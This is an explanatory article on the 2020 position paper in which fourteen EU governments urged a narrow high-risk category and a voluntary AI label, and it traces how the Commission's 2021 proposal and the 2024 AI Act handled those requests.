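# The 2020 Position Paper of Fourteen EU Governments on Innovative and Trustworthy AI

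## How fourteen governments came to write a joint paper on AI rules

*Innovative and Trustworthy AI*, subtitled "Two Sides of the Same Coin", is a short position paper on how the European Union should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Denmark and 13 other EU member states sent it to the European Commission, the EU's executive, in 2020. The others were Belgium, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Spain and Sweden. The copy on the Czech government's website is undated, but *Politico* reported on the paper on 8 October 2020, in an article that the website AI-Regulation summarised.

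In 2020 the European Commission was writing the law that became the AI Act. The fourteen governments accepted that some AI needs binding rules, but they wanted the "high-risk" category subject to those rules to be "the exception rather than the rule". They wanted voluntary tools, such as labels, to cover much of the rest. The main dispute was over how broad the high-risk category should be, since that determines which companies must meet the new requirements and which only have to follow existing laws.

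The number of signatures also mattered because the governments later vote on the Commission's proposals in the Council of the EU. A law of this kind normally needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Fourteen states cannot pass a law alone, but they can block one if they all vote against it. The paper does not threaten to do so, and ends with an offer to engage "actively and constructively".

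Press accounts emphasized different parts of the paper. Research Professional News' *Research can be used to assess shortcomings, ministers say* presented it as a call for evidence-based rules. *EU regulators ponder potential avenues to address AI*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, described a coalition urging a "soft law approach", meaning non-binding tools such as self-regulation and codes of conduct. The paper contains both requests, but it also supports "a risk-based legislative framework" where existing law falls short, which readers of the soft-law headlines could easily have missed.

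### Why governments write before there is a draft

With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose an EU law. The governments and the European Parliament can amend the proposal, but they start from the Commission's text. A government that wants to influence that text therefore has to act before it is published. In its general reply to the Commission's 2020 consultation, the Danish Government tried to shape the coming proposals, while also saying it would "form a position on the specific legislative initiatives" as the Commission presented them.

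Governments usually do this through a non-paper, an informal document in which one or more of them state a view. It is not legally binding, even on the governments that write it. Non-papers are routine. The Danish Government, for example, later referred to one on data protection rules that it had handed to Commissioners Michael McGrath and Henna Virkkunen on 29 April 2025. The 2020 text is headed "position paper", but it was the same kind of document, and the summary of *Politico*'s report calls it unofficial.

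Directorate A, which covers artificial intelligence and digital industry in DG CNECT, the Commission department for digital policy, was responsible for the work on the AI law. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) wrote their *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* under a contract with this directorate. According to Berlucchi, in *AI Act, Europe and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, its director, Lucilla Sioli, was in charge of the work on the AI Act, and Commissioner Thierry Breton set the political direction. Regulation was only part of her job. A speaker biography, the OECD's *Lucilla Sioli*, gives the directorate's mission as strengthening European competitiveness by helping industry make the best use of digital innovations. An appeal to competitiveness therefore matched a task these officials already had, though that alone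 is not evidence that the fourteen governments persuaded them.

Governments had an unusually long time to influence the AI rules because the Commission consulted the public before proposing them. Martin Ulbrich of the Commission's AI policy team explained the delay at EuroDIG's *Fighting COVID19 with AI* (2020), an online workshop held on 12 June. The Commission's president had originally announced a regulation within the first 100 days of her term, but the subject turned out to be too complicated, so the Commission first published a consultation document and asked for the widest possible input. Ulbrich summed up its attitude to AI as a very strong "yes, but". At the time of the workshop, two days before the deadline, the team had about 600 submissions and expected 800 or 900. More than 1,250 stakeholders eventually commented, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working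 Document Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the finished proposal in April 2021.

### The White Paper's plan

The consultation document was the White Paper on AI of 19 February 2020, in which the European Commission argued that existing EU law on data protection, discrimination and product safety already applies to AI, but that authorities may struggle to enforce it. If nobody can reconstruct how a system reached a decision, it is hard to prove that the decision broke the law. General EU safety law also had gaps, because it covered products but not services and dealt mainly with risks present when a product goes on sale, whereas software can change afterwards. The Commission also worried that member states would each take a different approach, and cited as one example Denmark, which had just launched the prototype of a "Data Ethics Seal".

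Its answer was to put binding requirements on high-risk AI and leave other AI under existing law. To decide what is high-risk, the White Paper proposed a two-part test. An application would have to meet both conditions:

- It operates in a sector where significant risks are likely, given what people typically do there. The law would list these sectors exhaustively, and the White Paper suggested healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector.
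- The particular use within that sector is itself likely to create significant risks, such as injury, major damage or legal effects on a person's rights.

The test has two parts so that it can exclude low-risk software in a listed sector. Healthcare would probably be on the list, but a fault in a hospital's appointment-scheduling software will not normally endanger anyone, so that software would stay outside the category.

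The Commission then added exceptions for uses that would count as high-risk in any sector. It named recruitment and other situations affecting workers' rights, as well as remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition that picks people out of a crowd by checking them against a database. It said that further uses affecting consumers could be added.

Developers or users of high-risk AI would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy and human oversight, and the system would be assessed before reaching the market. For all other AI, the White Paper suggested a voluntary scheme in which companies could earn a quality label by following the same or similar requirements. Once a company joined, the requirements would be binding.

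This plan left more undecided than it seems to. The sectors and exceptions it listed were only examples, and both halves of its test depended on the undefined word "significant". The high-risk category could be narrow or very wide, depending on how the drafters settled these points.

### From Denmark's reply to a joint text

The consultation was due to close on 19 May 2020. The Commission extended it to 14 June, according to *An Intelligent Trust AI White Paper* by the IIEA, an Irish think tank. On 17 June Simon Kollerup, the Danish minister for industry, business and financial affairs, forwarded his government's reply to the Danish parliament's business committee. His ministry explained in a note to the committee that the Commission wanted reactions before continuing its work towards regulation (Erhvervsministeriet 2020).

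Most of the substance is in a fourteen-page annex. The Danish Government supported new rules for serious risks, including discriminatory decisions and physical injury, but insisted that the definition of high-risk AI stay narrow. It wanted high-risk AI to be "the exception rather than the rule" once lawmakers had identified the uses that carry serious risks. That phrase, which later came to represent the joint paper, was in a Danish document by mid-June.

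The annex also strongly backed a voluntary European label, and Denmark was preparing a labelling scheme of its own. At the EuroDIG workshop, Ulbrich shared the panel with Mikael Jensen, the head of the new Danish scheme, which covered IT security and responsible data use. Jensen described nine criteria, one of them about algorithms and AI, with stricter demands on companies whose data or organisation carried more risk. The scheme had been tested with consumers and companies but was not due to launch until the end of 2020, so Denmark was recommending a model that had not yet been used in the market. The annex cited a 2019 Danish study in which 65 percent of citizens said a label would influence their choice, though people do not always shop the way they say they will.

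The next step was a declaration on 22 June 2020 by the D9+, an informal group of digitally advanced EU states. Ten governments signed it: Denmark, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. The D9+ (2020) declaration is brief and general. It calls for a single market for AI and a risk-based approach, but does not mention the two-part test, labels or soft law. Its most consequential sentence is a promise to "engage with other member states in order to formulate a joint position".

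The joint paper fulfilled that promise, and a comparison of the three texts shows where its wording came from.

| Point | Danish Government, June 2020 | D9+, 22 June 2020 | Denmark and 13 other EU member states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the high-risk category | "the exception rather than the rule" | no mention | "the exception rather than the rule" |
| When new law is needed | for risks "not best tackled by existing legislation" | no mention | for risks "not tackled by existing legislation" |
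| Purpose of a label | "empower consumers to make the ethical choice" | no mention | "empowering them to make an ethical choice" |
| Quality of the rules | "clear and operable" | "clear, operable and futureproof" | "proportionate, operable and futureproof" |

The D9+ declaration also shows signs of Danish influence. It calls trustworthy AI "a trademark for the EU", a phrase that also appears in Denmark's general reply to the consultation. All this evidence fits the press accounts. The summary of *Politico*'s report says that Denmark initiated the paper, and Justicia's *EU nations call for 'soft law solutions' in future Artificial Intelligence regulation* (2020) says that Denmark "spearheaded" it. Matching phrases cannot prove who drafted the text at each stage, but Denmark has the strongest claim to it.

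France, Latvia, Portugal and Spain joined between June and October, bringing the group to fourteen. This gave it considerably more weight, because France and Spain are among the EU's largest states and Poland had been the only large one among the original ten. Some of those ten also had more senior officials sign the paper than had signed the declaration. Estonia went from its chief information officer to a minister, the Czech Republic from a deputy minister to a deputy prime minister, and Poland from an undersecretary to the minister of digital affairs.

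By September the Commission had published an inception impact assessment, an early outline of the options for a law. One option was to pass no new law and rely on industry-led soft law. Orgalim, a European industry association, endorsed that option in *Digital transformation* (2020), published on 10 September. The fourteen governments, writing at about the same time, instead wanted soft law alongside legislation.

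### What changed on the way

The joint text moved away from Denmark's reply on one important point, how to identify high-risk AI. In June the Danish Government called the White Paper's two-part test "a good starting point", because an exhaustive list of sectors, combined with the application, could make the rules predictable. In the later text, Denmark and 13 other EU member states wrote that "serious risks cannot solely be determined by the sector and application". They argued that such a test would probably put too much AI in the high-risk category and would give a static picture of where AI is in use.

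These positions are closer than they look. Denmark had already warned that the test could create grey zones and miss nuances, and had asked for a built-in risk assessment that would consider how likely the harm is. The joint paper kept these doubts, made probability part of its method and dropped the praise. Neither text names a government that wanted the change, and any of the thirteen co-signatories could have asked for it.

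The joint paper left out some of Denmark's more specific requests. Denmark wanted to exclude statistical models from the definition of AI, but the joint paper calls only for further discussion and a clear definition. Denmark was also wary of treating any use as high-risk regardless of sector, and would have accepted this only for a short, closed list. The joint paper does not address the White Paper's exceptions, so it gives no common view on recruitment software or facial recognition, two of the most sensitive uses in the debate.

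### Who signed and who did not

Justicia called the signatories digital ministers, which is roughly right. Those from Belgium, France, Poland, Portugal and Spain held digital portfolios. Those from Denmark, Finland and the Netherlands came from business or economy ministries, and the Estonian, Irish and Swedish signatories had trade in their titles. The other three were the Czech deputy prime minister, Latvia's minister for environmental protection and regional development, and Luxembourg's prime minister, who was also its communications and media minister.

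Each signature is "for" a country, so the paper formally represents whole governments. But no minister of justice, the interior or labour signed it, although the law it discusses would affect policing, courts and workers' rights, which those ministries are usually responsible for. The paper's emphasis on growth and competitiveness is what one would expect from the ministries that did sign.

Thirteen member states did not sign: Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. Germany's absence stood out most because it held the rotating presidency of the Council at the time, and Justicia pointed to a possible conflict between Germany's position and the paper's softer line. For the others, a missing signature is weak evidence of disagreement. Malta, for example, already had a voluntary certification system for AI, which the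 White Paper mentions in the same passage as Denmark's seal.

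## What the paper asked for and how its argument works

Denmark and 13 other EU member states started from the single market. They did not want each country to write its own AI rules, because a company might then have to adapt its product at every border. They suggested two familiar EU tools: harmonisation, where all countries apply the same rules, and mutual recognition, where each country accepts products that another has approved. This part of the paper is an argument for EU legislation. Most of the rest concerns how much that legislation should cover, and it runs roughly in this order:

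1. Check whether existing law already deals with the risks of AI, with the help of research, experiments and pilot projects.
2. Where it does not, fill the gap with risk-based legislation that protects "existing public values and fundamental rights".
3. Define both AI and "serious risks" clearly.
4. Judge risks by their potential impact and their probability.
5. Keep high-risk AI the exception, and give companies practical guidance, especially small ones.
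6. Avoid new requirements that overlap with existing ones, such as those in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which all AI must follow anyway.
7. Encourage companies to go further through standards and soft law, including a voluntary European label.

Under the first two steps, somebody has to find a gap before lawmakers write a rule, but some harms are hard to document. The digital rights organisations EDRi and Access Now made this objection in *Attention EU regulators*, published on 21 October 2020. They asked how a person who stays away from a protest because the city uses live facial recognition could quantify the lost freedom. They wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that whoever develops or uses an AI system would have to show in a public assessment that it does not violate human rights. This requirement would apply to every use of AI, which made the proposal very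 different from the fourteen governments' approach.

The joint paper neither accepts nor disputes the gaps that the White Paper described. It therefore leaves unclear whether the governments thought the case for legislation was already complete and, if not, how much checking remained.

The sixth step is easier to defend. Diagnostic software may already need approval as a medical device, and a second approval under an AI law could repeat the same tests. The Danish Government had raised this example in its June reply to the Commission. It also wanted enough certification capacity in place before the rules took effect, and the joint paper has a similar request. If too few people are qualified to carry out the assessments, even safe products will be delayed.

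### Judging risk by impact and probability

In the fourth step, the fourteen governments asked for an "objective methodology" to replace the White Paper's two-part test of sector and use. It would consider how bad a harm would be and how likely it is. They did not set thresholds, give a formula for combining the two measures, or say who would make the assessment. Any application of their test is therefore an illustration, including the table's application to three systems.

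| System | White Paper's two-part test | Impact and probability (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital appointment scheduler | In a listed sector, but the use is not normally dangerous: not high-risk | An error usually means a delay. Low impact, so not high-risk even if errors are common |
| Tool that diagnoses cancer from scans | In a listed sector, and the use is dangerous: high-risk | Very high impact. The result depends on how often the tool is wrong and whether a doctor notices |
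| Filter that rejects job applications | Recruitment is not among the suggested sectors, so it usually fails the test, but a separate exception makes it high-risk | Considerable impact on a person's livelihood. The result depends on how likely unfair rejections are |

The scheduler is not high-risk either way. Whether the other two systems are high-risk depends on choices that the paper leaves open. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the diagnostic tool misses a tumour in one scan out of 1,000 and the filter wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in ten. If the law required both high impact and high probability, the diagnostic tool might not qualify because its errors are rare, and the filter might not qualify because a rejected job application is less serious than an untreated cancer. If regulators instead multiplied impact by probability, a very severe harm could make up for a low probability,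 and both systems might count as high-risk.

The number of people affected also matters. Missing a tumour in one of every 1,000 scans seems a small risk to an individual patient, but a tool that reads 100,000 scans a year would miss 100 tumours. In June the Danish Government had asked for an assessment of both individual and societal risks, which would at least require regulators to look at both figures.

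A further difficulty is that two of the Danish Government's requests are close to circular when combined. It wanted lighter treatment for AI that only supports a human decision than for AI that decides alone, and it wanted the law to require human oversight of high-risk AI. Its example of such oversight was diagnosis, where a doctor "must have the final say", which makes the AI a support tool. The doctor's involvement could lower the tool's risk enough to take it out of the high-risk category, and the rule requiring the doctor would then no longer apply. The joint paper avoids this problem because it does not mention human oversight.

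It also matters who estimates the probability. Denmark said in June that developers or users of AI should assess for themselves whether they need certification, perhaps with an online tool that gives immediate guidance. Developers and users know their systems best, but they also have a reason to give a low estimate. If the product is new, there is no accident record that anyone else could use to check that estimate.

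### Would the two-part test have caught too much?

The fourteen governments rejected the two-part test partly because it would "likely categorise too much AI as serious risk". This complaint is strange, because the test covers only uses that are in a listed sector and also pose significant risks. If lawmakers drop the list of sectors and keep the same standard of risk, the high-risk category stays the same size or grows.

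The complaint makes more sense if the two tests measure risk differently. A regulator using the two-part test might treat "cancer diagnosis" as one dangerous use and include every product sold for that purpose. It might also set a low bar for "significant" risk. A test based on probability could assess each product separately and leave out the reliable ones. But the White Paper's test already depended partly on whether significant risks were *likely* to arise from a use, which is a rough version of impact and probability. The fourteen governments were asking for a more precise form of what the Commission had already proposed.

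The fourteen governments did not argue against the White Paper's exceptions, which treat uses such as recruitment as high-risk in any sector. They would have had a better case there, because these exceptions do extend the high-risk category beyond high-risk uses in high-risk sectors.

The second complaint was that the test gives a "static picture" of where companies use AI. This is more convincing, because a fixed list of sectors will go out of date. But an outdated list often covers too little, since a dangerous use in a new sector would escape the rules until somebody amended the list. The complaint therefore supports a more flexible test but gives little reason to expect a smaller high-risk category.

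Flexibility also removes some of the predictability that Denmark had praised in June. A company can look up its sector in a few minutes, but estimating the probability of harm takes data and expertise that small companies often lack. To address this, the joint paper proposes a carefully constructed assessment with practical guidance. That might be enough, but only if the guidance includes the thresholds missing from the paper.

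EDRi and Access Now agreed that an objective methodology is essential. But they objected to deciding in advance that it should produce a short list, because the purpose of identifying risks is to protect people's rights.

The ministers might have answered that most AI, such as spam filters, carries little risk, so an honest assessment would produce a short list anyway. That prediction may well be right, but if the assessment found serious risks in many uses of AI, the governments would have to choose between following their method and keeping the list short.

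### The economic case for a voluntary label

For AI in general, the fourteen governments wanted to give companies incentives to do more than the law requires. They argued that soft law lets regulators learn about a fast-changing technology before they commit to binding rules. This argument is partly convincing, because a code of conduct is easier to correct than an EU law. But the companies that volunteer will probably be the more careful ones, so regulators would learn less about the companies they are most worried about.

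The governments' main example was a European label showing which AI applications are secure, responsible and ethical. The reasoning, familiar from economics, is that customers usually cannot see how a company built its AI or what it does with their data. A careless company can therefore skip costly precautions and still look as good as a careful one. A label lets customers recognize and choose the careful company, which gives others a reason to improve. Greater trust also raises demand for AI as a whole. The governments hoped that this would give European companies a "first-mover advantage" over foreign competitors.

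The argument's main weakness is that companies with something to hide do not have to apply for the label. Customers could treat a missing label as a warning only once most careful companies have one. Until then, a missing label may just mean that a company is small, busy or unaware of the scheme.

Customers also have to notice the label and believe it, which can take a long time. Varefakta, a Danish mark for products whose labelling an independent body has checked, dates from 1957. A survey cited by Smith and Barratt (2020), in *Varefakta-mærket fra forbrugertillid til købsbeslutning*, found that 66 percent of Danish consumers knew it and 59 percent considered it trustworthy. These are good results for a label, but a new AI label would lack Varefakta's six decades of history.

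A label also does little for people who don't choose the product. Rejected applicants have no say in which recruitment filter an employer buys, and few patients will ask which diagnostic tool a hospital uses. The label works best for consumer products, where the person who chooses is also the person at risk. The paper lists businesses and public administrations among the label's users, but the label would protect other people only if these buyers cared about harm to them.

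Even a successful label can cause problems. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Voluntary labelling schemes in Danish construction* warns that such schemes can make unlabelled building materials harder to sell, raise prices and keep innovative products off the market. If large buyers of AI insisted on a label, developers would need it to sell to them, even though it was officially voluntary. The Danish Government saw a similar risk in June. It wanted the label's criteria to be easier to meet than the rules for high-risk AI, so that ordinary developers would not end up following those rules in practice, but easier criteria also make a label less informative.

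### What Denmark's own label shows

Denmark's business authority and its competition and consumer authority conducted the 2019 survey that the country cited in its June reply, according to the Danish Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs' *New seal for IT-security and responsible data use is in its way* (2019). In the survey, 65 percent said that a label would influence their choice, and more than 80 percent of consumers said they would avoid shopping at companies they suspected of handling their data irresponsibly.

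The 80 percent figure is of limited help to the case for labels because it describes what people do once they are suspicious, and a scandal in the news is more likely to make them suspicious than a missing label is. More than 80 percent of those surveyed would avoid a suspect company but only 65 percent would respond to a label, so at least 15 percent would avoid the company but not respond to a label. The survey was also about data, so it cannot show how people would choose between AI products. The business authority had also helped to develop the label whose appeal it was measuring.

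Later figures on labels in general are less encouraging. *I 2022 var prisen på krisen vigtigere end mærker*, from Dansk Erhverv, the Danish Chamber of Commerce, reports that 54 percent of Danish consumers said they gave weight to labels and certifications in everyday shopping, down from 64 percent in 2018. Many cared more about price, and high inflation may explain part of the fall. Dansk Erhverv is one of the organisations behind the Danish data label, so it had no obvious reason to understate the value of labels.

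That label became the D-seal (*D-mærket* in Danish). A consultancy specialising in behavioural design developed the prototype in four weeks in 2019, and a private foundation gave 18 million kroner for further work. DataEthics.eu's *Danish Companies Behind Seal For Digital Responsibility* criticised the early plan for having no independent auditing or governance. The ministry had expected the seal to launch in the first half of 2020, but it did not launch until 2021.

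By then the scheme did include inspections. Jensen (2021) explained in *Danmarks nye mærkningsordning for it-sikkerhed og ansvarlig dataanvendelse* that a company first evaluates itself for free, then pays for an inspection before it can receive the seal. The price ranged from 2,800 kroner for companies with fewer than ten employees to 52,250 kroner for those with 250 to 999. The scheme had eight criteria, down from the nine planned in 2020, and one still covered AI.

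The D-seal certifies whole companies rather than specific products or services, whereas in the joint paper the fourteen governments wanted people to see which applications they could trust. A company with excellent passwords, backups and staff training can still sell a poor recruitment filter. The seal's AI criterion should help, but most of its criteria are about other things. Even a popular D-seal would therefore be only indirect evidence for a label on AI products.

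The Danish seal's popularity is hard to establish. At the launch, over 50 companies were going through certification, according to Information Age's *Denmark launches seal of approval for tech*. That is a respectable start for a new scheme, but the figure counts applicants and doesn't measure interest among their customers. More recent descriptions of the seal omit the number of companies that hold it. One of them, the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Pioneering Responsible Technology Development*, presents the seal as a source of competitive advantage. The same catalogue reports that more than 1,500 companies registered for another voluntary Danish tool, a carbon calculator, within six months. The two aren't directly comparable, because registering for a calculator is much easier than passing an inspection, but the lack of a figure for the seal does not suggest wide uptake.

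The seal was still on offer in April 2026. *What is the D-mark?* (2026), a page from the security training company SecureFirst, recommends it for winning public contracts, working with larger companies and preparing for NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law. A vendor's page is weak evidence, but this pitch is quite different from the one in 2020. It relies more on professional buyers and legal requirements than on consumers making an ethical choice.

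### Was the paper a plea against regulation?

Readers in October 2020 could find very different accounts of the paper. According to the summary of its report, *Politico* described governments that wanted existing rules or soft law to cover most AI, a view they partly shared with some companies. EDRi and Access Now went further, describing a "strong anti-regulation position". DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, read the paper almost the opposite way, citing it in *Fostering global collaboration towards trustworthy AI* (2020) as support for new rules targeted at high-risk uses.

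The fourteen governments supported a "risk-based legislative framework" that they expected to include a certification procedure, so it is wrong to call their paper anti-regulation. They called soft law a "supplement to existing legislation", so they did not want labels to replace the law. Some officials at the time did oppose an AI law. IAPP quoted Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, as saying "I don't think we should create a special law" for AI. Filipa Calvão, the head of Portugal's data protection authority, agreed with him, although Portugal's government had signed the paper.

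*Politico*'s version is much closer to the text. The governments wanted to look for gaps before considering new legislation, and they warned against "burdensome barriers and requirements". Their position can fairly be called light-touch in that they wanted binding rules to cover few systems, but it is less clear how strict they wanted those rules to be. They wrote nothing about fines, the quality of training data or what a system would have to do to pass certification, so a government could sign the paper and later support either strict or lenient requirements for high-risk AI.

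## What the Commission's proposal and the final law took from the paper

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, about six months after the press reported on the joint paper. It wanted one binding law for high-risk AI and voluntary codes of conduct for other AI, broadly the combination the fourteen governments had requested. But it rejected the voluntary label, their most specific request.

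The European Commission gave its reasons in its *Impact Assessment* (2021), which compared five options with a baseline of no new AI law. The costs are the Commission's estimates of the maximum for 2025.

| Option | What it would do | Cost of meeting the requirements | Cost of verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create a voluntary EU label | €0 to €3 billion, depending on how many companies join | None |
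| 2 | Regulate sector by sector, or use by use | No estimate | No estimate |
| 3 | Set binding rules for high-risk AI | €100 million to €500 million | About €100 million |
| 3+ | Add voluntary codes of conduct to option 3 | As option 3, plus whatever volunteers spend, up to €3 billion in total | Slightly more than option 3 |
| 4 | Set binding rules for all AI | About €3 billion | €1 billion to €3 billion |

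Options 1, 3 and 4 have the same five requirements, on data, documentation, information for users, human oversight and accuracy. Option 1 applies them to companies that volunteer, Option 3 to companies that develop or use high-risk AI, and Option 4 to everyone.

Option 2 would have let lawmakers tailor the rules to each problem, for instance by updating the law on machinery and writing a new one for recruitment software. Officials thought this could protect people very well in the areas it covered. But the laws might define AI differently, and lawmakers would probably pass each one only after the problem had become obvious.

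The Commission chose option 3+. It considered option 4 disproportionate because most of the extra money would go on systems that pose little risk. It preferred 3+ to option 3 because risk is a matter of degree. A system just below the high-risk threshold can still do harm, and a code of conduct gives its developer some reason to take precautions.

Option 3 also included measures that are not in the joint paper, such as a ban on general social scoring by public authorities and a duty to tell people they are dealing with a chatbot when they might mistake it for a human.

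### Why there is no label

Officials considered a label both as a replacement for binding rules (option 1) and as a supplement to them. Under option 1, the label would not cover developers who chose not to join. Officials also expected some governments to find it insufficient and pass national laws, which would split up the single market. They rated option 1 no better than the baseline at protecting people, giving companies legal certainty or improving enforcement.

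The fourteen governments wanted a label alongside legislation, and the European Commission had different reasons for rejecting this version:

- It could be too complex and costly for small companies.
- Buyers might confuse it with the CE mark, which high-risk AI would carry to show that it meets EU law.
- Writing standards for the huge variety of low-risk AI would take a long time.
- The public consultation had produced mixed reactions.

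The cost argument is weak, because the same officials wrote that small companies would join the scheme in option 1 only if the benefits outweighed the costs. The risk of confusion is a better reason. If a recruitment filter had a CE mark and a spam filter had a "Trustworthy AI" label, a buyer could easily conclude that the spam filter had passed the tougher test.

About 50.5 percent of consultation respondents found a voluntary label for lower-risk AI useful or very useful, while 34 percent disagreed, a more favourable result than "mixed" suggests. The Council had called for a labelling scheme in June 2020, and the European Parliament had supported one for AI that is not high-risk.

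In the same passage, officials mentioned the joint paper by Denmark and 13 other EU member states, calling it a "recent non-paper" from ministries, and quoted its request for a "voluntary European labelling scheme". The drafters therefore knew about the request when they turned it down.

The Commission's proposal and the final law offered lighter codes of conduct instead of the visible mark that the paper had proposed to help customers choose. Industry associations would write the codes, companies would check their own compliance, and the Commission would neither approve nor enforce them. A company that falsely claimed to follow a code could face action for an unfair commercial practice. The codes are still soft law of the kind the governments wanted.

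### How the Commission estimated the size of the high-risk category

The fourteen governments wanted high-risk AI to be the exception, and the Commission estimated that 5 to 15 percent of AI applications would be high-risk. It based this estimate on the assumption that such applications would be rare, not on a count of systems. The Commission acknowledged that lawmakers had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses, but it reasoned that the category would cover "exceptional circumstances", so "no more than" 5 to 15 percent of applications should fall within it.

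The cost estimates depend heavily on this number. Officials assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop. Meeting the requirements would add at most about €10,000, or €6,000 to €7,000 after subtracting the cost of what a careful company would do anyway. Officials rounded this up slightly, to roughly 4 to 5 percent of the development cost. Applying that rate to their highest forecast of AI investment in the EU in 2025, €65 billion, gives about €3 billion. Taking 5 to 15 percent of that gives €150 million to €450 million, which they widened to €100 million to €500 million.

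If high-risk AI accounted for 30 percent of investment, the same method would give about €900 million. The calculation also treats a share of applications as a share of investment. A diagnostic tool probably costs more to build than a simple chatbot, so a small share of applications could account for a larger share of investment.

The totals also leave out human oversight, which the Commission expected to cost users €5,000 to €8,000 a year where a system needs it. Twenty hospitals using the same diagnostic tool could together spend €100,000 to €160,000 a year on oversight, far more than the developer's one-off cost.

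The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the European Commission's own quality-control body, approved a revised draft of the assessment but found that it still did not clearly justify its cost levels or present their sources (*Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion*, 2021).

### How the paper's requests fared

The table follows the main requests through the April 2021 proposal and the Act that the EU adopted in 2024.

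| Request | Proposal, 2021 | Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge risk by impact and probability | Severity and probability help decide which uses join the high-risk list | Also defines "risk" as the combination of the probability and severity of harm |
| Do not rely only on sector and application | Lists specific uses within eight areas | Keeps the eight areas and revises the uses |
| Make high-risk AI the exception | Leaves most AI outside the list | Adds an exemption for some listed systems, in Article 6(3) |
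| Define AI clearly | Broad definition with a list of techniques, including statistical approaches | Drops the list and focuses on a system's ability to infer how to produce outputs |
| Avoid overlapping requirements | Fits AI checks into existing product approvals | Keeps this, but some users, mainly public bodies, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights |
| Support standards and soft law | Technical standards for high-risk AI, codes of conduct for the rest | Keeps both |
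| Create a voluntary European label | No | No |

The Commission's proposal matches the paper most closely in its change to the two-part test of sector and use. The Commission wrote that broad sectors are "not really helpful" for finding high-risk uses. Document management in a court carries little risk even though justice is a sensitive sector, and a dangerous use can appear in a sector that seems safe. Under the proposal, AI in products such as lifts and medical devices would be high-risk if it served as a safety component and the product already needed approval from an independent body. For other AI, officials screened a large pool of uses, starting with 132 from a draft international standards report. They applied ten criteria, including how many people a system could harm, whether those people could avoid it, and whether the harm was reversible.

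But the list is still organized by sector. The proposal let the Commission add new uses only within the eight areas, which include education, employment and law enforcement, and only if they were at least as risky as uses already on the list. The final Act kept this limit, although it also let the Commission remove uses. Covering a dangerous use outside the eight areas therefore requires a change to the law itself. The power to update the list only partly answers the governments' complaint that a fixed list gives a static picture.

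The Act also considers probability at a different level from the one the paper seems to suggest. Lawmakers and the Commission consider it when deciding whether a type of use belongs on the high-risk list, but a developer cannot remove a product from the list by showing that it rarely makes mistakes. A hiring filter is high-risk whether it wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in ten or one in 10,000.

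Officials considered letting developers use general criteria to classify their own systems, which is close to what the Danish Government had suggested in June 2020. They concluded that this might catch uses missing from the list, but that it would be more costly for companies to work out whether the law applied to them, and they would be less certain of the answer.

Self-assessment remained, but at a later stage. Once a system is on the high-risk list, its developer can usually check for itself whether the system meets the requirements. Remote biometric identification systems need an outside assessment unless the developer has applied the relevant standards. One reason for relying on internal checks was that few people yet had the expertise to audit AI. The joint paper had similarly asked for enough capacity and competence in certification.

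Standards became more important than the paper implied. The governments had mentioned them together with soft law, but under the Act they help companies comply with binding rules. If a developer follows an official "harmonised" standard, its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Developers can choose not to use the standard, but they must still meet those requirements.

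The fourteen governments had asked for evidence before legislation. A supporting study for the Commission by Renda and colleagues found strong evidence that some uses of AI can significantly affect fundamental rights. But the Commission conceded that "robust and representative evidence" of actual harm was scarce, partly because nobody was monitoring AI systematically. It still proposed a law, which included a public database of high-risk systems and a duty to report serious incidents. It therefore expected the law to produce some of the evidence that the governments had wanted first.

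### The exemption in Article 6(3)

Under the 2021 proposal, every system intended for a listed use was high-risk. Lawmakers loosened this during the negotiations. Under Article 6(3) of the final Act, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, it must do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents or finding duplicate applications;
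- improve the result of something a person has already done, such as polishing the language of a finished document;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews the result;
- prepare for an assessment, for example by translating the documents that a person will use.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. In recruitment, a tool that detects duplicate applications could qualify for the exemption, but a filter that ranks applicants by evaluating their personal characteristics could not.

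Developers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. Under the 2024 text, they must document their reasoning before selling the system and register it in the EU database. Authorities can ask to see the documentation but do not have to approve it in advance. This brings back some of the self-classification that the Commission had rejected in 2021.

Article 6(3) helps keep high-risk AI the exception, but the fourteen governments did not ask for this mechanism. It more closely resembles Denmark's separate request in June 2020 for lighter treatment of AI that only supports human decisions. Its four conditions concern a system's task rather than its error rate, so even a very reliable system remains high-risk if its task is too important.

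### Did the paper influence the law?

The Commission's reference to the 14 ministries shows that the drafters knew about the paper. But the reference concerns a request the drafters refused, so it is weaker evidence that the paper influenced them.

The timing makes it hard to credit the paper for the requests that succeeded. The Commission published its inception impact assessment, the early outline of its options, on 23 July 2020, according to Agence Europe's *Commission publishes initial impact assessment on artificial intelligence* (2020). *Politico* reported on the paper 11 weeks later. In its reply to the outline, CCIA (2020), a technology industry association, commented on two options already in it, soft law (option 1) and a voluntary label (option 2). Bitkom (2020), the German digital industry association, wanted to combine soft law with option 3b, binding rules for high-risk AI. The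 outline also included a combination of options, according to ALLAI's *Next phase of the European AI regulation process*, a response from a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI.

The idea of a voluntary label was even older. Gasparotti and Harta (2020), in *European Strategy on artificial intelligence*, assessed a draft of the White Paper that leaked in January 2020, and the draft's first option was a voluntary label. Denmark may have influenced the draft, since it was already developing its own seal, but the joint paper came too late to do so.

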